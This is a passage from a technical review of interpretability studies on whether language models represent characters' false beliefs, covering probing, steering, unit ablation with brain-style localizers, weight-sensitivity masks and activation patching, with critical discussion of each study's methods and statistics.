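| Away from "matches the facts" | 84% | 49% | 41% | 65% | 46% | 44% |
| Towards "matches the belief but not the facts" | 85% | 66% | 58% | 63% | 74% | 38% |

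The belief direction alone barely affected either model. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the much stronger signal for the facts overpowered it. The direction in the last row nearly doubled Mistral's score on both versions. In DeepSeek, it mostly replaced errors about false beliefs with errors about true ones, and the score on both versions ended up lower than with random steering.

This direction comes from the probe that predicts both labels at once. It corresponds to the last row of the table about Noor, where she misses the swap and the statement names the original milk. Steering along it may therefore make the model answer as if the character had missed the event, which would improve its answers about false beliefs but worsen those about true ones.

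Some of Mistral's improvement also had little to do with beliefs. The paper lists the 33 false belief stories, out of 100, for which steering corrected the model's answer. In three of the first nine, the unsteered model had described the right belief but put the wrong option letter in front of it. For example, it chose the letter for "crushed and unsuitable" and then wrote that Juan believes the tomatoes are ripe and perfect.

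The direction carried over to other tasks. When Mistral had to predict an action instead of a belief, its accuracy on false belief stories rose from 30 to 40 per cent. On false belief questions from ToMi, whose stories are written quite differently, it rose from 64 to 71 per cent. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed. So the direction seems to affect more than one story template without improving the model in general. But MMLU has no questions about outdated photographs or records, so it can't show whether the direction is specific to minds.

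### Larger and fine-tuned models

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, repeated the probing on 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They probed the whole activation at each layer instead of single heads.

Accuracy in reading the true state of the world was close to 100 per cent from the first few layers in most models, and reached 95 per cent even in the smallest Pythia model. Accuracy in reading the character's belief rose only in the middle layers and varied much more between models. It was about 80 per cent for Llama-2-13B and 60 per cent for Pythia-12B, a model of similar size trained on about a seventh as much text. Pythia-12B's low score fits the earlier finding that what characters saw had almost no effect on its answers.

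Fine-tuning helped the smaller models most, raising belief accuracy by up to 29 percentage points in Llama-2-7B and 26 in Pythia-6.9B. It made little difference in Llama-2-70B. By contrast, Trott and colleagues found that post-training had no significant effect on how accurately models completed their passages. One possible reason is that the probes read an activation at the end of a statement that may be right or wrong. A base model's task rarely requires evaluating the statement at that point, but a model trained to give good answers may do so routinely.

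Bortoletto and colleagues fit curves relating accuracy to model size, and report an almost perfect fit for Llama-2. They had only three sizes of each type of model, so the fit is weak evidence about larger models. Much stronger models have appeared since Llama-2-70B was released in 2023.

### What the control tasks rule out

A probe on Llama-2-70B has thousands of adjustable weights, so it might find a pattern in almost anything. To check for this, Bortoletto and colleagues retrained the probes on randomly shuffled labels, and accuracy fell to chance. They also retrained the probes on only the 2 to 1,000 directions along which the activations varied most. The probes usually kept most of their accuracy, so they did not need thousands of weights.

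They conclude that the probes capture structured representations of belief and not spurious correlations, but the shuffled-label result is too weak to support this. When the labels are random, nothing in the training texts helps predict the labels of new texts, so any probe, however flexible, should score about 50 per cent on them. The result mainly rules out mistakes such as the same text appearing in both the training and test sets.

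Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks, in a more demanding version. They gave each word the same random label wherever it appeared. A flexible probe could memorise these labels and still do well on new sentences, so the comparison showed how much of its accuracy might come from memorising. An equivalent for BigToM would need random labels attached to something that recurs across stories, such as a phrase.

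A probe could often label the facts correctly by detecting that a statement describes something bad, without any information from the story, and neither control addresses this. The correct statement always describes the situation after the change, and in many BigToM stories the change is a mishap, such as flowers wilting, tomatoes getting crushed or a power cut turning off a projector. This simpler explanation might be why accuracy on the facts was so high even with a tiny model and in the earliest layers. Probing the statements without their stories would test it.

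### Why the belief is more sensitive to wording

Bortoletto and colleagues also changed the prompts in four ways that left the right answer the same.

| Change to the prompt | Accuracy on the character's belief |
|---|---|
| Ten random tokens before the statement | Generally lower |
| An unrelated statement as well | Lower in all the models |
| "In the end" before the statement | Generally lower |
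| A sentence giving the character's initial belief | Higher |

Accuracy on the facts stayed high, at about 95 per cent even with the unrelated statement. The researchers had expected "in the end" to help, because it makes clear that the statement is about the end of the story.

Their experiments don't establish why the belief is more fragile, but it's probably because the model has to combine more information to work it out. An error about whether Noor saw the swap makes the label for her belief wrong without affecting the label for the facts. If the wording of the statement often reveals the facts, as the mishaps suggest, the label for the facts would also stay correct through many changes to the rest of the prompt.

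The unrelated statement is a hard test for the probe. In the published example, the text ends with "The water valve is closed", so the probe has to read Noor's belief from an activation at the end of a sentence about a valve. Lower accuracy there doesn't necessarily mean that the model no longer represents her belief, because the information could still be available at an earlier word.

### Improving answers by editing activations

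Bortoletto and colleagues then tried to improve the models' answers by steering each model with the average difference between its activations after right and wrong answers. The share of stories for which Llama-2-13B-chat got both versions right rose as follows. The middle column gives the results Bortoletto and colleagues got with Zhu and colleagues' method.

| What the model had to infer | No editing | Steering selected heads | Adding the averaged difference |
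|---|---|---|---|
| A belief from what the character saw | 47% | 59% | 91% |
| An action from what the character saw | 38% | 47% | 54% |
| A belief from an action | 31% | 48% | 87% |

On the first task, accuracy rose from 84 to 97 per cent for true beliefs and from 56 to 94 per cent for false ones, whereas DeepSeek showed a trade-off. A single vector can't contain the answer to every story, so the model must already have had much of the information it needed without using it. But a vector made by comparing right answers with wrong ones may represent correctness in general. The same may be true of Kim and colleagues' theory-of-mind direction.

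Some of the smaller gains are doubtful. Before editing, Llama-2-7B and three Pythia models scored exactly 44 per cent on true beliefs, on false beliefs and on both together in all three tasks, as they would if they always chose the same option letter. Many of their scores then rose to exactly 54 per cent, perhaps because the editing made them choose the other letter. The best layer and strength of the edit also varied between scores, which makes the gains look larger than a single fixed edit would produce.

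As a check, the researchers used stories in which the event changes nothing, such as a musician starting to play while Noor works. They report that editing improved every model's score on these stories too. But the published scores are identical to those for the true belief stories in all 12 models, both before and after editing, so the table may contain a copying error.

### Video and real conversations

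Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, extended this approach to models that process video as well as text. Their test, GridToM, has 1,296 short videos with written descriptions. In each video, two characters move between three rooms on a grid, and a character sees what happens in another room only if the door is open.

The models showed a familiar bias towards false beliefs. Given both video and text, GPT-4o was right about every false belief but only 6 per cent of true ones, while people were almost always right about both. Li and colleagues then trained probes on the attention heads of two smaller models, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL. In many heads from the middle layers onwards, the probes could separate the texts and videos labelled correct from those labelled incorrect.

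These probes are weaker evidence than the ones for Noor that the model represents a character's belief separately from the true state of the world. A "correct" label required both the right character's view and the right conclusion from it, so a head that responded to correctness in general could score well. The researchers also chose among all the heads using only 148 samples, a quarter of which were for validation, so some heads may have scored well by luck.

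With steering along the probe directions, LLaVA-Next-Video got both answers right in 22 per cent of story pairs, up from 0.8 per cent but still below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. For Qwen2-VL, Li and colleagues report that true belief accuracy rose from 26.6 to 60.4 per cent while false belief accuracy stayed at about 97 per cent. They report that it got both answers right in 31.2 per cent of pairs, but if these figures came from one run, that share would have been at least 57.8 per cent. They may have used different settings for different scores.

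*Beyond Words* (Jafari, Hua and colleagues, 2025) used human negotiations instead of invented stories, with Llama-3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. In dialogues about dividing food, water and firewood, linear probes identified both negotiators' mental states at most 5 per cent of the time. A second language model, trained to answer questions about the first one's activations, did so up to 46 per cent of the time. But those activations also carry the content of the dialogue, so the second model may have worked out what the negotiators wanted by itself, and the result doesn't show that the first model had done so. The study did not compare what people believed with what was true, so its results don't bear on whether models represent the two separately.

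### What a probe on a non-mental record would add

Even two perfectly accurate probes would show only that the model's activations for Noor's story differ according to what she believes and according to what is in the pitcher. That counts against the simplest frequency explanation, in which one familiar phrase leads to one answer, because no single phrase in the story determines whether a statement matches her belief. But BigToM's stories share a template, and a model could have learned how "does not see" changes the answer in texts of that kind.

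The probes can't rule out the general-mechanism explanation either, because Noor's false belief is also an outdated record of what the pitcher contained.

To test that explanation, a researcher could replace Noor with a sensor that logs what is in the pitcher. The sensor either registers the swap or misses it, and the statement describes the log's contents. The four rows and their labels would stay the same, so the log would be exactly as hard to read as the belief. None of the four studies trained probes on such a log.

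If the heads in layer 10 of Mistral carried the log as well as they carry Noor's belief, and a probe trained on one worked on the other, it would be more accurate to call them heads for outdated information. If they carried beliefs but not logs, even though the model answered questions about both equally well, the distinct-mechanism explanation would gain real support. The researcher would also have to vary the wording, as in any comparison between beliefs and photographs. If steering Mistral along the direction that made it attribute more false beliefs also made it report more outdated logs, the effect would not be specific to minds.

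## Disabling the parts of a model that respond to mental-state stories

In an ablation experiment, researchers disable some of a model's units and measure what it can no longer do. Unlike a probe, ablation can test whether some units matter for answering questions about Sally's belief but not about a photograph, as the distinct-mechanism explanation predicts. Choosing which units to disable is hard because a model can have a hundred thousand or more, so researchers have borrowed a selection procedure from brain imaging.

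### How a localizer selects units

Neuroscientists often define a brain region by what it responds to rather than by its anatomy. They give each person two sets of texts, together called a localizer, that differ in the kind of content under study, and pick out the places that respond more to one set. Saxe and Kanwisher's belief and photograph stories have become a standard localizer.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this procedure to language models, beginning with language itself. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded every unit at the output of every layer. For each unit they then calculated Welch's t:

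t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

The means are the unit's average activations for the two sets, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of texts. A high t means the difference between the averages is large compared with the noise. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers of 4,096 units, or 131,072 units, so the top 1 per cent is about 1,311. Experimenters usually ablate these units by holding them at zero while the model reads a text. As a control, they disable the same number of other units.

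The method worked very well for language. Mistral-7B normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", and it still did so with 1 per cent of its units disabled at random. With its top 1 per cent of language units disabled, it repeated the word "fool". Across ten models, disabling only the top 0.125 per cent clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks.

But sentences and non-words are about as different as two sets of texts can be. Stories about beliefs and stories about photographs are both ordinary English, so the differences between them are smaller and the number of stories matters more. Suppose a unit's activation averages 1.2 for belief stories and 0.8 for photograph stories, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. With ten stories of each kind:

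t = 0.4 / √(0.25/10 + 0.25/10) ≈ 1.8

A ranking always has a top 1 per cent, even if no unit distinguishes the two kinds of story. With ten stories of each kind, noise alone would put about 1,300 of the 131,072 units above a t of 2.6. The unit in the example would therefore usually fall outside the top 1 per cent, and the experimenter would disable units that had scored higher by luck. With 100 stories of each kind, its t would be about 5.7 and it would easily be selected.

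### What an ablation has to show

Even when disabling the selected units lowers scores on belief questions, those units may do nothing specific to minds. The results of an ablation might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Units held at zero | Belief questions | Photograph questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Control units | 86% | 87% |
| Units selected with belief stories | 66% | 69% |

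On belief questions, disabling the selected units costs 20 points more than disabling the control units, which is a clear causal effect. But it also costs 18 points more on photograph questions:

specific effect = (86 − 66) − (87 − 69) = 2 points

A researcher who tested only belief questions would report a theory-of-mind network, when the units mostly serve outdated information of any kind.

A larger specific effect could still mislead, because almost any damage tends to hurt a harder task more. Neuropsychologists deal with this by looking for a double dissociation, a pair of opposite results that a difference in difficulty can't explain. Here that would mean also finding a different set of units whose loss harms photograph questions more than belief questions.

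Experimenters sometimes use the units with a t close to zero as controls and call them the least active, but such units may be very active. If a unit's activation averages 5.0 for both kinds of story, its t is zero, and holding that activation at zero could disrupt everything the later layers do. The units that a general mechanism would use to keep track of an old location might also respond equally to Sally's belief and to the photograph. The localizer would then miss them, and some might end up among the controls.

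### Ten stories of each kind

AlKhamissi and colleagues extended their method to theory of mind, with weak results. Disabling the selected units lowered theory-of-mind scores significantly more than disabling random units in only four of the ten models. They report a very small p-value for those four as a group. If they grouped the models by whether the effect appeared, that p-value is weak evidence, because the selection itself would make the group show an effect.

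Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They tested 11 language models and five vision-language models, which also process images, with between 3 and 90 billion parameters. To select theory-of-mind units, they contrasted ten false belief stories with ten false photograph stories. They selected a second set of units by contrasting hard sums with easy ones. In people, this kind of contrast identifies the multiple demand network, a group of mostly frontal and parietal areas that become more active as many kinds of task get harder.

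The researchers set the top 1 per cent of units to zero and compared the damage with that caused by zeroing the bottom 1 per cent and 15 random selections. The 11 language models then answered questions from ToMi, from OpenToM, which has longer stories, and from FANToM, which uses conversations.

Disabling the top units did not lower scores significantly more than disabling the controls. On a mathematics benchmark, disabling the bottom units of the arithmetic ranking lowered scores significantly more than disabling the top ones. On all three theory-of-mind tests, disabling the units selected with arithmetic lowered scores more than disabling those selected with belief stories.

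We would expect the last result if hard sums and stories about beliefs both depended on a general mechanism, such as one for keeping intermediate results available. But the arithmetic contrast may have selected units that matter for almost everything. It is also hard to interpret why disabling the belief units had no effect. With so few stories, the researchers may have disabled mostly the wrong units. And if the general-mechanism explanation is right, comparing them with stories about photographs should not identify the important units.

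Jamaa and colleagues cautiously conclude that their results call the localizer into question. They suggest adding a different contrast, such as 48 stories about people in pain and 48 versions without the pain, and keeping only the units that respond in both contrasts. They also suggest recording activations inside each layer, not only at its output.

### A localizer with 1,400 items

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether models use the same machinery for theory of mind and for pragmatics, which concerns what speakers imply. Across their 48 models, accuracy on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.68. Larger models tend to do better at both, but theory-of-mind accuracy predicted pragmatic accuracy better than general language scores did, even after they accounted for size and post-training. Some other general ability could still explain the link, so they also ran ablations on 20 models with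 7 to 72 billion parameters.

They had GPT-5 write 1,400 new items modelled on material from brain-imaging studies, with 100 for each kind of story or question.

| Set | Items about minds | Control items |
|---|---|---|
| LatentBeliefs | False beliefs; unfulfilled desires | Outdated photographs and records; descriptions of people; descriptions of other things; hidden mechanical causes |
| CommunicativeIntent | Lies; irony | Literal remarks; irrelevant remarks |
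| GameBeliefs | What a player in a money game believes | How much money the player ends up with |
| MoralIntent | Knowingly putting a friend in danger | Harming oneself by accident |

One control item describes a printed bus schedule. Unlike a photograph, the schedule is wrong about the present, because the agency has since moved Route 9 an hour later. The model has to say whether the bus leaves earlier or later according to the schedule.

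The researchers built eight localizers from the four sets and their combinations. Three used a stricter rule, which compares each kind of target item with each kind of control item and keeps the lowest t. A unit with a t of 6 against photographs but only 0.5 against descriptions of people may just respond to people, and this rule gives it a score of 0.5. As described, the selection uses the size of the score and ignores its sign, so a unit that responded much more strongly to one kind of control item than to target items could also be selected. The strict and simple rules had similar effects.

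For each localizer, the researchers set at most 1 per cent of the units to zero and tested six predictions. As a control, they used the same number of units that responded about equally to both kinds of item.

| Prediction about disabling the selected units | Estimate (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It lowers theory-of-mind scores | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | Held |
| It lowers them more than disabling control units | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | Held |
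| It lowers pragmatic scores | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) | Held |
| It lowers them more than disabling control units | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | Held |
| It does not lower general language scores | 0.13 (−0.10 to 0.35) | Held |
| It lowers pragmatic scores more than language scores | 0.17 (−0.07 to 0.41) | Failed |

If the estimates are in log odds, as is usual for this regression, a model that starts at 60 per cent on theory of mind would fall to about 54 per cent with the selected units disabled and to about 55.5 per cent with the control units disabled. The difference of about 1.5 percentage points is credible, in the sense that its interval excludes zero, but disabling the control units would cause about three quarters of the same drop.

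The failed prediction bears on whether the selected units are specific to pragmatics. Tsvilodub and colleagues measured general language ability with BLiMP and with a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The units may matter more for pragmatics than for these tests, but the interval is too wide to tell. It is also too wide to say with much confidence that disabling the units left general language ability intact.

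The averages hide large differences between the localizers. Relative to the controls, the effect on theory-of-mind scores was 0.49 for GameBeliefs, 0.27 for the simple version of LatentBeliefs and 0.14 for the strict one. For the other five it was slightly negative. The seven localizers other than GameBeliefs average less than 0.01, so the overall result depends almost entirely on GameBeliefs.

GameBeliefs was also the only localizer for which disabling the selected units credibly lowered general language scores. In one of its stories, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes the offer to 1 euro and Ben rejects it. The target question is about what Ben believes, and the control question is about how much money he will have. Asking both questions about the same story controls for differences between stories, but the answers still differ in form. One is a statement about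 Nora or the glitch, and the other is a sum of money. The researchers recorded activations just before the answer, so they may have selected units that prepare one form of answer.

LatentBeliefs is therefore better evidence. Its effect of 0.27 would be nearly 7 points beyond the control for a model scoring 60 per cent, and its control items include outdated records.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then tested 13 of the models on tasks that don't involve minds. In the entity-tracking task, a model is given a list of boxes and their contents and has to identify what is in one of them. Disabling the selected units affected entity tracking about as much as theory of mind, and for most localizers, including LatentBeliefs and GameBeliefs, it impaired entity tracking most of all. The effect on analogies, such as matching "clothing: jacket" with "bird: pigeon", was smaller or followed a different pattern.

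The researchers suggest that theory-of-mind and pragmatic tasks may share entity-tracking mechanisms, as the general-mechanism explanation would predict. The ablation supplies no evidence for units specific to minds, but it doesn't rule them out, because 1 per cent of a model is more than a thousand units and could include both mind-specific and general ones.

### Why the two studies disagree

The number of stories is more likely to be the main reason for the difference than the choice of models, since both teams tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. Jamaa and colleagues compared ten stories with ten, whereas the simple LatentBeliefs localizer compares 200 items with 400. Tsvilodub and colleagues also checked their selections by choosing units using nine tenths of the items and testing them on the rest. The units from most of the simple localizers still responded differently to the two kinds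 of item. A stable localizer doesn't necessarily pick out units with a causal role, though. MoralIntent was among the most stable, but disabling its units did no more harm than disabling the controls.

The teams also scored answers differently. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the probabilities of the possible answers, while Jamaa and colleagues had the models write an answer. A damaged model may still give the right option the highest probability but fail to write it in a usable form. Written answers are closer to how people use these models, but this general damage could hide a small difference between the effects of disabling the selected units and the control units.

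As a control, Tsvilodub's team disabled units with a t near zero rather than random units, so the effects they measured depend on how much those units matter. If those units are important, the comparison understates the effect of the selected ones. Jamaa's team did disable random units, so their controls are less likely to explain why they found no effect.

The two results may also conflict less than they seem to. Jamaa's team tested each benchmark separately with 11 models, and could easily have missed a difference of 1.5 points. Tsvilodub's team pooled results from 20 models, eight localizers and about 20 benchmarks per model, so it had a much better chance of detecting a difference that small.

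### Changing a few thousandths of a per cent of the weights

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) altered some of each model's weights, or parameters, instead of disabling units. They looked for the weights whose alteration would most increase the model's error on theory-of-mind stories. Their paper, *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, later appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence*.

For each story k and weight i, the gradient gₖᵢ measures how much the penalty on the correct final word changes when the weight changes slightly. The researchers averaged the squared gradients over n stories:

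Hᵢᵢ ≈ (1/n) × Σₖ gₖᵢ²

The squaring matters because gradients can cancel. If a weight has gradients of 3 and −3 on two stories, their average is zero but Hᵢᵢ is 9, so the model's answers are very sensitive to that weight. The researchers then chose a mask m, a list of ones and zeros that marks a fraction κ of the d weights in a matrix:

m = argmax Σᵢ m(i) × Hᵢᵢ, with exactly κd ones

The sum is largest when the mask marks the weights with the highest Hᵢᵢ, so the formula selects the top fraction κ. Altering all of these weights also damaged the models' language abilities. The researchers therefore made a second mask from ordinary web text and removed from the first mask any weight that appeared in both. They set each remaining weight to the average of the unselected weights in its matrix.

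The fraction κ ranged from 0.0002 to 0.005 per cent, depending on the model. For Llama 3 8B it was 0.003 per cent, about 240,000 weights before the researchers removed the overlap. They tested the models on Kosinski's stories. The last column of the table gives perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | False belief, wrong label | False belief, moved object | Object never moved | Average of all eight conditions | Perplexity |
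|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66% → 32% | 48% → 20% | 63% → 50.5% | 61.7% → 49.0% | 6.1 → 7.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 87.5% → 96% | 68% → 64% | 60.5% → 60.5% | 60.8% → 51.7% | 8.3 → 8.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55% → 25% | 42.5% → 12.5% | 62.5% → 42.5% | 66.9% → 43.4% | 6.9 → 8.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 18.5% → 54.5% | 10.5% → 13% | 35.5% → 41.5% | 38.3% → 38.1% | 7.5 → 8.2 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 74% → 73% | 60.5% → 62.5% | 65.5% → 77% | 61.8% → 63.4% | 7.8 → 7.7 |

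The average fell by 6 to 23 points in 13 of the 14 models other than Jamba. Altering the same number of random weights had almost no effect. These results are striking for such small changes, but the researchers tried about 25 values of κ for each model and reported the one that did the most damage, which exaggerates the typical effect.

The damage does not look like the loss of an ability to represent false beliefs. False belief scores fell most in Llama 3 8B, but in its instruction-tuned version the score on wrong labels rose, while accuracy fell from 41 to 17 per cent when the character had opened the container. Qwen 2.5 7B lost 20 points even on stories in which nobody moves the object, which a model can answer by reporting where the object has been all along.

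Wu and colleagues trace the damage to the way most current models represent word order. An attention head computes a list of numbers called a query at the current word and another called a key at each earlier word. The larger their dot product, the more attention the earlier word gets. In rotary position encoding, the model first rotates pairs of numbers in the query and the key by an angle that depends on the word's position p:

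angle = p × (1/50,000)^(2m/d)

Here m is the index of the pair and d is the number of features in the head. Early pairs rotate more from one word to the next than later pairs do. After both rotations, position affects the dot product only through how far apart the two words are.

The largest values in the queries and keys were concentrated in a few of these pairs, mostly slow ones, as were the selected weights. Altering those weights changed where attention went. Many heads normally give most of their attention to the start of the text, which seems to serve as a default when nothing else is relevant. In the cases the researchers examined, the average angle between the query and the key at the start grew from 66.5 to 69.2 degrees, and both vectors became slightly shorter. By those averages, their dot product fell by about a fifth, and attention then shifted elsewhere. In one example, a head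 that had attended to words such as "the" and "of" began attending to commas.

Jamba doesn't use rotary encoding, and none of the values of κ lowered its average score. This fits the proposed explanation, but Jamba also differs from the other models in much of the rest of its design.

A model that misplaces its attention should have trouble with many tasks, and these models did. Most of them got worse at repeating a passage word for word, especially a long one, and scored lower on MMLU. Perplexity rose by about a fifth in Llama 3 8B, although Wu and colleagues call the perplexity changes marginal. MMLU scores fell less in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics and moral scenarios, which they regard as closer to theory of mind. But logical fallacies was also among the subjects with larger drops, and spotting a fallacy doesn't require thinking about anyone's beliefs.

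The second mask may have failed to protect these abilities because of how its weights were selected. The researchers measured the penalty only at the end of each story, where the right word is usually one that appeared earlier, such as "drawer". In web text they measured it at every word, and most words are not copies of a particular earlier one. Excluding the weights that matter for average web text from the mask could therefore still leave in it many that the model needs to find and copy an earlier word.

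Neuroscience News reported that models use "a small, specialized set of internal connections" for social reasoning. The experiments support "small" much better than "specialized".

### Neurons shared by social tasks

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far for a separate social reasoning mechanism. The researchers tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each item has two versions with different correct answers. For example, the correct answer is "joyful" for "Ali just won the competition" and "sad" for "Ali just lost".

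They selected neurons inside each layer by their estimated effect on the answer:

attribution = (activation in original − activation in alternative) × gradient

The gradient here measures how much the model's preference for the right answer changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. If a neuron's activation differs greatly between the two versions but the gradient is zero, the neuron's attribution is zero. A t-test might rank that neuron near the top because it doesn't measure effects on the answer.

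Han and colleagues then disabled the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for one task and tested the model on another. They disabled each neuron by giving it the activation it would have had in the other version of the item. In Sally's story, this would mean running the false belief version with a few neurons set as if she had seen the move. They chose this over setting the neurons to zero because neurons rarely take that value in normal use, and zeroing them could cause unrelated damage. Zeroing gave similar results, so their success probably owes more to how they selected neurons than to how they disabled them.

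| Domain used to select the neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | Less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 |

Disabling the social neurons lowered scores on other social tasks about four times as much as on non-social tasks. Disabling the neurons from each of the other domains also hurt that domain most, a double dissociation that the localizer studies did not find. The formal tasks include tracking a variable's value through a short program, which resembles entity tracking. But the 2.0-point loss is an average over all the non-social tasks, so a larger loss on a few of them would barely change it.

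Shared vocabulary could produce some of this pattern, since social tasks mention people and feelings, but Han and colleagues found more overlap between tasks than the similarity of the prompts would predict. GPT-2 represents the meanings of such words but can't do the reasoning tasks, and it had no comparable separation between the three kinds of reasoning. Similar answers may still contribute to the overlap, because three of the nine social tasks are about emotions, and neurons that make a word like "joyful" more likely than "sad" could be used in all three.

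"Social" is also a much broader category than theory of mind. Only two of the nine social tasks are about beliefs or goals, and the others cover emotions, relationships and norms. If every pairing counts equally, 42 of the 72 pairings that go into the 7.9 points involve neither of those two tasks. None of the 46 tasks asks about an outdated photograph or record. The neurons that matter for a character's belief could therefore overlap more with those for an old bus schedule than with those for Ali's joy, and the division into four domains would look the same.

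## False beliefs compared with outdated photographs

In June 2026, Idil Sahin completed an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth College that compares how a language model processes false beliefs and outdated photographs. Sahin gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct matched prompts about each and looked for the attention heads that affect its answers. The aim was to determine whether the model has circuitry specialised for minds, has memorised the usual stories and their endings, or relies on more general computations. These possibilities closely match the distinct-mechanism, frequency and general-mechanism explanations.

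### Copying an activation from one story into another

Sahin used causal mediation analysis. If changing a story changes the model's answer, some of the model's components must carry the effect to the output. An experimenter can find these components by activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another.

Two versions of Sally's story differ only in whether she sees the marble move from the basket to the box. The experimenter runs the model on the false belief version and saves the output of every attention head, then runs the true belief version with one head's output replaced by the saved one. All later layers use the replacement. If the answer shifts towards "basket", that head carries some of the information that makes the two answers differ.

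Log odds give the size of the shift. Suppose the log odds of "basket" over "box" are 2.0 for the false belief version and −2.0 for the true belief version, and that replacing one head's output raises the second figure to −1.0:

effect = (−1.0 − (−2.0)) / (2.0 − (−2.0)) = 0.25

That head accounts for a quarter of the difference. The experimenter repeats this for every head (Qwen2.5-14B has 1,920) and averages the results over many pairs of stories.

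A head with a large effect might carry the information that Sally's belief is out of date, or just the word "basket". To distinguish these, the experimenter can copy the head's output between two stories that have the same answer.

| Story | The marble moves | Sally is | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies the activation | From box to basket | Away | Box |
| Receives the activation | From basket to box | Watching | Box |

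The model will still output "box" if the head carries the answer, but it should switch to "basket", the old location in the second story, if the head carries the information that Sally's belief is out of date. Neither story on its own has "basket" as its answer. This kind of test requires prompts that vary the belief, the state of the world and the right answer separately, as Sahin's do.

### The same heads for beliefs and photographs

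Sahin found two groups of heads. Heads in the middle layers track whether an initial representation no longer matches the current state of the world. They affect the answer whether the representation is a character's belief or a photograph, even though the photograph stories involve nobody's point of view. Heads in later layers retrieve the word for the answer. The two groups work together, so the first presumably influences which location the second retrieves.

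In the thesis, Sahin concludes that the findings count against both memorisation and a mechanism specific to minds. Sahin suggests that models may instead solve classic false belief problems by reusing a general mechanism that detects when a representation no longer matches reality.

This is the most direct evidence so far for the general-mechanism explanation. It would also help explain why Jamaa and colleagues found no special effect when they disabled units that responded differently to belief and photograph stories.

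However, a head that matters in both kinds of story could still matter more for beliefs, just as the temporo-parietal junction responded to photographs but more strongly to beliefs. The same head could also use a different signal for each, since each head in this model outputs 128 numbers and could carry information about beliefs along one direction and about photographs along another. A stricter test would be to copy a head's output from a false belief story into a story with an up-to-date photograph. If the model then gave the old location for the photograph, the two signals would be interchangeable.

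There is a good case that models do not simply store each plot with its ending. The case against a broader learned pattern is weaker, because the photograph task has been in print since 1990 and articles often describe it alongside the false belief task, so a model could have learned one pattern for both. But if that pattern worked for any object and any record, and responded to whether the record was out of date, it would be hard to distinguish from a general mechanism.

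The thesis covers one post-trained model and one family of stories, and undergraduate theses don't go through journal peer review. The middle-layer heads might also respond to any earlier state of the world, even if no belief or photograph represents it. Asking the model where the marble was at the start of a story without Sally or a camera would test this.

### How a model looks up what a character knows

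A signal that a representation is out of date doesn't indicate whose representation it is. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how models connect each character with what that character knows. They worked mainly with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, but also analysed a larger Llama model and the Qwen model that Sahin used.

In their stories, two people are working in a busy restaurant. For example, Bob fills an opaque jar with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. If the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the right answer is "coffee". If it is asked what Bob believes the cup contains, the right answer is "unknown", which the instructions tell the model to use when a character is unaware of the contents.

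The model gives each character, container and drink an internal label, called an ordering ID, that marks whether it came first or second. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels for Carla and the cup along with the label "second drink". When the question mentions Carla and the cup, their labels reach the last position in the text. Attention heads match them with the copies stored at "coffee" and copy the label "second drink" to that position. Later heads use that label to find the word "coffee".

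Prakash and colleagues call the first of these steps the binding lookback and the second the answer lookback. Both resemble a pointer in a computer program, which holds the address of a piece of data instead of the data. A model reads a story before it reaches the question, so storing information where the model can retrieve it later is useful.

The clearest evidence comes from patching the activation at the last position. The researchers wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. When they copied the activation from this story into the original one in layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied activation evidently represented "first drink", which is beer in the original story. After layer 56, copying the activation made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the activation contained the word itself.

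Similar experiments located the other steps in the model's 80 layers.

| Information | Where it is | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the character and container | At their own words in the story | 20–34 |
| Those labels together with the drink's label | At the drink | 33–38 |
| The label of the right drink | At the last position | 34–52 |
| The name of the right drink | At the last position | After 56 |

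Adding the sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions" changes the right answer about Bob and the cup from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues propose a visibility lookback, in which the model creates a label for the relation between Bob and Carla and later uses it to retrieve information about her. Copying the activations of the visibility sentence from a story where Bob can see changed the answer only in layers 10 to 23. Copying the activations of the question and answer positions worked only after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when both were copied, as expected if the model has to match two copies of the label. The retrieved information seems to be Carla's own label, although this can't be confirmed from stories with only two characters.

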